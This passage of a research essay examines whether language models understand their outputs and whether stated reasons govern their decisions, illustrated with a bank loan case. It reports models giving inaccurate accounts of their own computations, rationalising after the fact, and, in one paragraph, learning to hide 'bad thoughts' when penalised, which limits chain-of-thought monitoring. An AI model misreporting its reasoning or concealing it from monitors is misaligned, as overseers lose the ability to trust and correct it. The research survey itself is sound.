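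Mancoridis and colleagues looked for further failures by having each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. They report an average rate of 0.62 and call it a lower bound, because they take any disagreement between the answer and the grade to reveal a misunderstanding somewhere. This is doubtful, because they also asked the models for slightly wrong answers, to catch graders that approve everything. If a model accidentally wrote a right answer and graded it as right, the procedure would count a misunderstanding, although the model had only failed to make a mistake on request. Such cases might help explain why o3-mini, which was so consistent about its own examples, scored 0.66 here.

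A larger gap in the study is that it didn't test any people. The claim that humans who can define a concept can also use it rests on examples of errors that people supposedly wouldn't make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for the sunk cost fallacy, which plenty of people could define and then fail to recognise in a stranger's story on Reddit, where the researchers found their examples of biases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

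The conclusion for the loan case doesn't depend on the exact rates. If a loan officer can explain well why lenders worry about unstable incomes, we might infer that she will handle the farmer correctly, which makes this a keystone question for her. We can't infer the same about a model that gives a good explanation, so the bank has to test separately whether it handles the farmer correctly.

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to make sense of such uneven performance by distinguishing three levels of understanding. The lowest is conceptual understanding. The next is *state-of-the-world understanding*, in which a model connects its concepts to represent particular facts and keeps track of changes. The highest is *principled understanding*, in which a model finds a rule that unifies many facts and no longer has to remember them one by one.

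Their evidence for the highest level includes *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to solve new ones. Networks typically become simpler inside when this happens, as one would expect if a compact rule replaces many memorised cases.

On this account, higher mechanisms don't remove the lower ones, and a single model may use memorised phrases for one task and a general rule for another. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' small transformer kept its old shortcut after learning to follow chains of variables. If memorised text produces a model's definitions and a different, weaker mechanism produces its examples, we should expect excellent definitions and poor examples. There is then no single answer to whether the model understands rhyme, but we can ask which mechanism handles each task.

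A rule can unify facts without explaining them, which is a problem for this account. A formula that compresses centuries of tide tables might predict every high tide without mentioning the moon, and someone who had only that formula wouldn't understand why there are tides. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the most important connections are often explanatory. So a network that has discovered a compact rule for predicting defaults may still not understand why people default. To show that it does, the engineer would need to find that it represents income as the source of repayments, and the test with the wealthy guarantor would be a first step.

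### Knowing why one said it

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The loan officer doesn't have to watch her hand to know that she is writing a refusal. If someone asks why, she can normally answer without looking for evidence.

Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't correct it by changing the list. But if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Someone's knowledge of her own intentional action is like the list, because the action is supposed to match the knowledge.

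A model's rationale could work as a list that guides its decision or as a record of that decision. Suppose an engineer lets a model write "The income is unstable, so I will refuse" about a loan, then replaces its decision with "grant" and lets it continue. If the model uses the sentence as a list, it should change the decision back to "refuse". If it generates a reason for granting the loan, the sentence was at best a record, and the model is now writing a new record to match the changed decision.

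This can't be the whole of knowing what one is doing. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is legible. But he does know what he is trying to do and why, and that is the knowledge relevant to rationales.

Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes a clear case of a model giving a mistaken account of how it reached an answer. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit had to be 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make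 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

That explanation is a good justification, because anyone who follows it can see that the sum must be 95. A model that can give similar explanations for other sums meets a good part of Hills's standard. But the explanation doesn't describe the process that the tracing found. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add separately. Their tracing method uses a simplified replacement for parts of the network and misses some of what happens, but the pathways it found are very different from carrying.

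People make the same mistake. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it by counting up in sevens. The model may also have answered a different question, since "How did you get that?" often means "How does one get that?", especially from a teacher. If it had written out the columns before answering, the carried 1 could have been part of how it reached the sum.

Sarkar argued that such failures are inevitable. The argument has three steps:

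1. When a model explains an answer, it runs again and produces more text that suits the request.
2. This run has no access to the weights, training data or activations that produced the answer.
3. Without that access, the explanation cannot reflect how the model produced the answer, even inaccurately.

Sarkar calls the result an *exoplanation*, because it comes from outside the process it claims to explain, and recommends that chatbots attach a warning to it. The conclusion would follow if the second step were true. But when a transformer writes an explanation in the same conversation, its attention heads draw on activations from earlier positions, including those where it computed the answer. Some information about the process is therefore available, but experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it.

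Sarkar also requires an explanation to describe the underlying mechanism. This is a demanding standard, and Sarkar concedes that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely meet it. A loan officer, for example, may truthfully say only that income mattered more to her than savings.

*Self-Interpretability*, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, tested whether models can give this kind of report. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. They then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at roughly 0.5, although the models had been trained only to choose. This correlation is somewhat below people's averages in the studies by Morris and colleagues.

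Random weights are a good control for the guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson suspected, because common sense can't tell anyone that this particular model gives more weight to ceiling height than to noise. The models must have got the information from something in themselves, though perhaps indirectly, by imagining a few choices and inferring their weights from them. And a report of a standing preference doesn't show that the model knows what produced a particular decision.

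This result is compatible with the addition case because Plunkett and colleagues asked about weights, while the addition question was about a method. People also report their methods less accurately than their weights.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looked for reports that depend on a model's internal state at the time. In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), he told models that he might insert a thought into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials he then added the pattern of activations associated with a concept. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of these trials. When he inserted nothing, it almost never claimed to detect anything. In successful trials the model reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred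 the thought from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word into the model's response, so that it appeared to have answered "bread" when asked what a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was a mistake. But if he also added the concept of bread to its activations from before the answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. This is evidence against Sarkar's second step, because the model's account of its answer depended on earlier activations. The result also resembles choice blindness, since the model explained a choice it hadn't made.

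In late 2025 Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the test of inserted thoughts on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, and got about the same success rate. But performance collapsed when they rephrased the question or asked the model to pick the concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strongly they had inserted a concept, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. It may have detected a disturbance more reliably than it could identify the thought.

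Even perfect detection would fall short of what Anscombe had in mind. She described someone who explains that he knocked over a cup because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. He knows this without investigating, but the face was only a cause of his movement, not his reason for it. A model that correctly reported "a thought about the postcode made me refuse" would likewise be reporting only a cause. To report a reason, it would have to have treated the postcode as counting against the loan.

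### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's original argument was about understanding, but he later described its conclusion in terms of consciousness as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this shift, which depends on his later view that meaning is subjective and tied to consciousness. Stevan Harnad, who has defended the Chinese room against its critics, also links understanding to conscious feeling. Some philosophers hold that a state can represent something only because of what it is like to be in it. Goldstein and Levinstein set this view aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have such states. Smithies holds that the representations involved in inference must be accessible to consciousness.

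Those who reject the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might understand Chinese without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have no special reason to require consciousness for understanding. Consciousness isn't among the abilities Hills lists or the criteria Beckmann and Queloz use for concepts. Lindsey says his experiments don't show that models have experiences.

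Whether a model can understand its own output depends partly on whether understanding requires consciousness. When the officer understands why an unstable income matters, she may consciously feel that she sees the point. But people also have this feeling when they are wrong, and a trainee who feels that he understands may still mishandle the farmer's application. So the feeling isn't sufficient for understanding why. It is harder to test whether the feeling is necessary, because in people it so often accompanies the abilities Hills describes. A model with all of these abilities and no experiences would show that they don't require the feeling, but nobody knows how to confirm that a model has no experiences.

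## Training networks so that their stated reasons govern their answers

A bank can ask that the reason in the refusal letter *govern* the refusal without settling whether the network has experiences or understands lending. Ordinary training does not aim to make stated reasons govern answers, but several recent methods try to do so, or at least to make the stated reasons more accurate.

### A pattern over many cases

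A stated reason governs a decision if the decision changes when something defeats the reason and stays the same when only irrelevant facts change, and if the reason has the same force in other cases where it applies. Each condition involves comparing decisions across cases, so a single refusal can't show that any of them is met.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that being responsible for an action requires a similar pattern. On their account, the action must come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. A loan officer who would reconsider for a guarantor with £100,000, but not for an otherwise identical one with £200,000, fails this condition. The mechanism must also react to reasons,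 but it is enough that in some possible case it would lead the person to act differently because she had sufficient reason to. They set this second standard low because weak-willed people, who see a good reason and ignore it, are still responsible for what they do.

That standard is too low for the bank, since a network that changed its decision for one guarantor in a thousand could meet it. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that people make a mechanism their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. No pattern in a network's loan decisions would show that it sees itself this way, so a reason could govern the network's decisions without the network being responsible for them.

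A network can meet one condition of governance, that its stated reason has the same force everywhere, and fail another, that irrelevant facts have no force. Suppose a network gives unstable income as its reason for refusing applicants. In one district it refuses 20% of applicants with steady incomes and 50% of those with unstable ones. In another, where the files are otherwise alike, it refuses 50% and 80%. An unstable income multiplies the odds of refusal by four in both districts, from 1:4 to 1:1 in the first and from 1:1 to 4:1 in the second. But being in the second district rather than the first also multiplies the odds by four, so the district, which is irrelevant, matters as much as the stated reason.

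The engineer can turn the conditions into a checklist. Suppose she applies it to the bank's two networks and finds that the income network ignores guarantors.

| Test | What governance by income requires | Postcode network | Income network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the earnings steady | refusal becomes much less likely | still refuses | grants |
| Add a wealthy guarantor | refusal becomes much less likely | still refuses | still refuses |
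| Change the postcode | no difference | grants | still refuses |
| Try another applicant with the same earnings and a better postcode | the earnings count equally | grants | refuses |

The income network passes three of the four tests, but an engineer who checked only what caused the refusal would have given it a full pass.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish doing the right thing from responding fittingly to the situation, which explains why ordinary rewards miss such failures. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has done the right thing, but has not responded fittingly. A reward for right actions would be the same for this donor as for one who gives because people are dying. Knoks and Slavkovik also list as a challenge for agents trained on human feedback that they can offer no real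 justification beyond "it maximized the reward".

### Running the reasons as a program

One way to make an answer depend on written reasons is to have an ordinary program, rather than the network, derive the answer from them. In "Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023), Qing Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a mixture of English and a formal language, such as Python. The program then executed the formal part to get the answer. This method beat standard chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks covering mathematics, planning, multi-step questions, and family relationships.

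For a loan, the model might write a short program that computes how much the monthly earnings vary and returns "refuse" if they vary by more than a third. If someone edits the earnings or the threshold, the answer changes as the program specifies. But Lyu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the execution. The model still writes the program by an opaque process, and it could write "a third" for applicants from one district and "a half" for everyone else. Each refusal would then follow strictly from its stated reason, but the applicant's postcode would have determined that reason. This is label encoding again, and although each program is easy to read, the problem is easy to miss if one sees only one program at a time.

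The bank could prevent this by approving a single program before any files arrive. The threshold would then be the same for everybody, but the program would not account for guarantors unless somebody had thought to include them.

Later methods let the network produce the final answer itself, but train it to depend on the reasoning it has written. Basu and Chakraborty describe several, including one of their own that rewards a model when removing a step changes its answer. They report a reward of −0.13 for their method and −0.34 for two rival methods. This improves the quantity they trained for, but doesn't show that the steps were good reasons. They also found that the models whose answers depended most on individual steps were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with whatever the user suggests. A model that closely follows its written reasoning will also follow a bad suggestion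 once it has copied that suggestion into the reasoning.

### Rewarding reasons that predict behaviour

The checklist compares decisions on altered files, and researchers can build such comparisons into training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do so in four steps:

1. A program adds a cue to a question with two possible answers, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of them. The model answers with and without the cue.
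2. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state openly that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to write something that lets the simulator predict correctly.
4. Training makes the reasoning that allowed correct predictions more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable.

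On problems about whether one sentence entails another, the simulator initially caught only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. After training, it caught 87%, and its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. Simply asking models for faithful reasoning worked much less well. Describing the test to them in the prompt was fairly effective, but training still beat the best prompt by at least 25 points on exam questions.

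In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion, wrote that the matter was minor and answered "No", without disclosing that her opinion had influenced the answer. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and would typically count as unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to fit her view, and again answered "No".

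The second answer is more honest, but her opinion still decided it. Hase and Potts accept this because they want the reasoning to show what the model relied on, and they take no position on what it should rely on. Like Anscombe's detective correcting his record, the trained model describes the decision more accurately but doesn't change it. The same training might lead the postcode network to write a refusal letter that cites the applicant's district. The bank would then learn what was wrong with the network, but the applicant would still be refused the loan.

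The improvement was also uneven. When Hase and Potts altered questions in more general ways, for example by asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only a few points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, and its reasoning was no more informative. Training on one kind of alteration didn't carry over to the other.

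The model also learned little about reporting cues that count *against* an answer, such as a note that marks an option as incorrect. The researchers scored the simulator by

$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})},$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that it catches and FPR is its rate of false alarms. For Qwen3-235B, training raised $G$ from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. The bank has cause to worry about this, because defeaters such as a guarantor are considerations against the answer that the model would otherwise give.

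### Reasons written for a known answer

Some training examples teach models to rationalise. Developers often have good answers without any reasoning, so they show a model the question and the answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. They then train a second model on the resulting examples, although this model will have to work without seeing the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far the visible answer steers the writing. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and reasoning $R$, they define *trajectory anchoring* as

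$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big],$$

where $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning written so far and the entropy $H$ measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. Suppose the model finds two next words equally likely when it can't see the answer, but gives one of them a probability of 90% when it can. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so that word contributes 0.53 to the average.

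The researchers tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. This slightly reduced the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. They compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires continually checking for that thought. The comparison is plausible, but they measured uncertainty about words and did not look inside the model for a checking process.

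Another approach worked better. The model first wrote a skeleton that gave each step a label, such as "plan", "inference" or "backtrack", and a summary without the step's result, such as "calculate the ratio". It then wrote the full reasoning from the skeleton. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3, although the answer was visible to the model throughout.

The student model Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, before this training. It scored 33.3 after training on ordinary reasoning written for known answers, and 44.2 after training on a refined version of the skeleton method. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to training data that contained little mathematics of that difficulty, rather than to rationalisation. The result still contrasts with the gains that Zelikman and colleagues got from hinted rationales, and with Cushman's claim that rationalising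 improves later reasoning. The skeleton method provides better examples of reasoning, but Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the students' answers came to depend on their stated reasons.

### Learning to describe the network's own workings

Researchers can also train a model on explanations that they have checked by experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) intervened on a target model, recorded the results, and trained an explainer model to predict them. The questions covered which inputs activate a given internal feature, how replacing an internal activation changes the output, and how deleting part of the input changes the answer. The loan applicant's question about the postcode is of the last kind.

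A copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained to describe the original model's features, scored 76.2 out of 100. A model almost nine times larger scored at most 74.1, and copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. The copy's lead over the larger model was wider on ordinary activations, which differed from the training examples, at 49.7 to 33.8. Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the model, did about as well as the copy, scoring 77.0 on features and 49.3 on ordinary activations. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations, which closely related models can share.

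The researchers kept the target fixed and trained only the explainer. An explainer for the postcode network could become excellent at reporting that the postcode mattered, but the network would keep making the same decisions. The bank would have a better record of how the network decides, and would need other training to change those decisions.

### Reasons that only look good

Rewarding a network for reasons that a grader, human or machine, finds convincing makes those reasons more plausible but may not make them more faithful. A prompting experiment by Basu and Chakraborty shows how easily plausibility can improve without faithfulness. They told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning about film reviews was necessary. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share that were really necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

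Penalising bad reasons can teach a model to hide them, as OpenAI found with "bad thoughts". One precaution, which OpenAI listed among its practices in September 2026, is to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that training does not directly reward the model for making it look better. The chain of thought is worth protecting because, according to Liu and colleagues, who built the models with deliberately faulty reasoning, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning could reveal far more misbehaviour than monitoring its actions alone. Even with this precaution, a reward for agreeable answers might still affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

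A blind grader also gives the model no incentive to use its written reasons. Liu and colleagues argue that post-hoc reasoning arises because training rewards a correct answer whether or not it depended on the chain. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. That result is in tension with Basu and Chakraborty's own view that reinforcement learning is what makes written steps matter. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the task, the training and the measure of faithfulness.

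The table compares what three kinds of reward could distinguish in the loan case. "Yes" means that the network would earn the full reward.

| What training rewards | Postcode decides, letter cites income | Postcode decides, letter cites postcode | Income decides, letter cites income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that a grader finds convincing | yes | no | yes |
| Reasons that predict decisions on altered files | no | yes | yes |
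| The same, plus decisions that ignore the postcode | no | no | yes |

Hase and Potts's method belongs in the second row. Another model, the simulator, does read the reasoning, but plausible, false reasoning gets no reward if it leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. The simulator is also an existing model that isn't trained alongside the first, so the two have less opportunity to develop a code that only they understand.

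To use the third row, somebody has to decide that postcodes are irrelevant. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, any sensible description of a moral situation must at least separate the relevant features from the rest. Counting correct predictions can't establish which features are relevant. The bank would also have to test facts that it left out of training, because a network that has learned to ignore postcodes may have switched to using the names of schools.

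### Writing the reasons down as rules

If people have to decide which considerations count, they could also write the considerations into the system. Federico Faroldi (2025) proposed a design for agents built around reasons, which such an agent weighs explicitly. Other researchers have worked out the weighing in a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. As *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) presents it, the logic has a set of facts $\mathcal{W}$, a set $\mathcal{D}$ of default rules of the form $X \to Y$, and an ordering that gives some rules priority over others. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of rules the agent currently accepts, the rules that come into play are

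$$\text{Triggered}(\mathcal{S}) = \{\delta \in \mathcal{D} : \mathcal{W} \cup \text{Conc}(\mathcal{S}) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)\}.$$

A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the accepted rules. A triggered rule binds the agent unless an accepted rule conflicts with it or a higher-priority triggered rule opposes it.

Suppose the bank writes the rule "unstable income → refuse" and gives higher priority to "wealthy guarantor → do not refuse". If an applicant has an unstable income and no guarantor, only the first rule applies, so the system refuses. Adding a wealthy guarantor triggers the second rule, which overrides the first. Changing the postcode does nothing, because no rule mentions it. The system passes the whole checklist by construction, and it can print the rules that settled each case. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency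 with GRACE* (2026), which proposes an architecture of this kind, describes such inferences as explicit justifications and adds that people can give feedback on individual cases. An officer who disagrees with a refusal could propose a new rule or priority, which is far easier than finding the right weights to change.

Two weaknesses remain. First, a person or a network has to decide whether an income is "unstable", and a network may apply the word more readily in some districts than in others. Second, a priority ordering compares rules one at a time, but a large deposit and ten years with the same employer might together outweigh an unstable income even if each alone is weaker. Premises can combine several facts, so the bank could add a rule for that pair, but ten considerations have 1,013 combinations of two or more. A network learns to add up many small considerations without anyone listing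 them. Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons vectors, which networks can be trained to strengthen, also add up, but in both cases nobody has approved the weights.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that no amount of training will close this gap, because optimisation is incompatible with being governed by norms and an optimising system can only mimic commitment to them. The argument exempts only architectures whose steps from one state to the next are not fully determined by maximising an objective. For language models, this comes close to the redescription fallacy. Optimisation sets the weights during training, but the trained network does not look up a reward before it refuses a loan. It might have acquired a procedure that responds to guarantors as it should, and only tests like those on the checklist can show whether it has. If responding to norms requires more than responding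 correctly, such as having a normative attitude, those tests won't show whether the network lacks it.

### What accuracy costs

Requiring an answer to rest only on reasons that can be stated will sometimes make it worse, by an amount that depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues gained accuracy, but they chose problems that a program can express. Camburu and colleagues lost about two percentage points when a network had to choose its label from a written explanation alone. Hase and Potts report a similar loss, usually one or two points, although they didn't restrict what the model could rely on. They suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would remove the loss. Putting things into words made models less accurate at recognising faces, so requiring them to use only stated reasons for that task would presumably reduce accuracy considerably.

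Suppose the bank's unrestricted network misjudges 8% of applicants and a network limited to approved reasons misjudges 9%. Over 10,000 applications, the restriction causes 100 extra mistakes. Some of those people will be refused loans they would have repaid, so the mistakes harm applicants as well as the bank. But the unrestricted network may be more accurate because it uses postcodes, which can predict default quite well where poverty is concentrated. In that case, better training won't recover the lost accuracy, because the loss comes from a decision not to judge people by where they live.

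The bank could also run both networks and send the applications on which they disagree to a loan officer. Like Herbert, the personnel manager, she would then have an unexplained recommendation that contradicts a reasoned decision. The unrestricted network may be responding to a real risk that nobody has put into words, or only to the applicant's postcode. She would need the engineer to find out which before giving its recommendation any weight.
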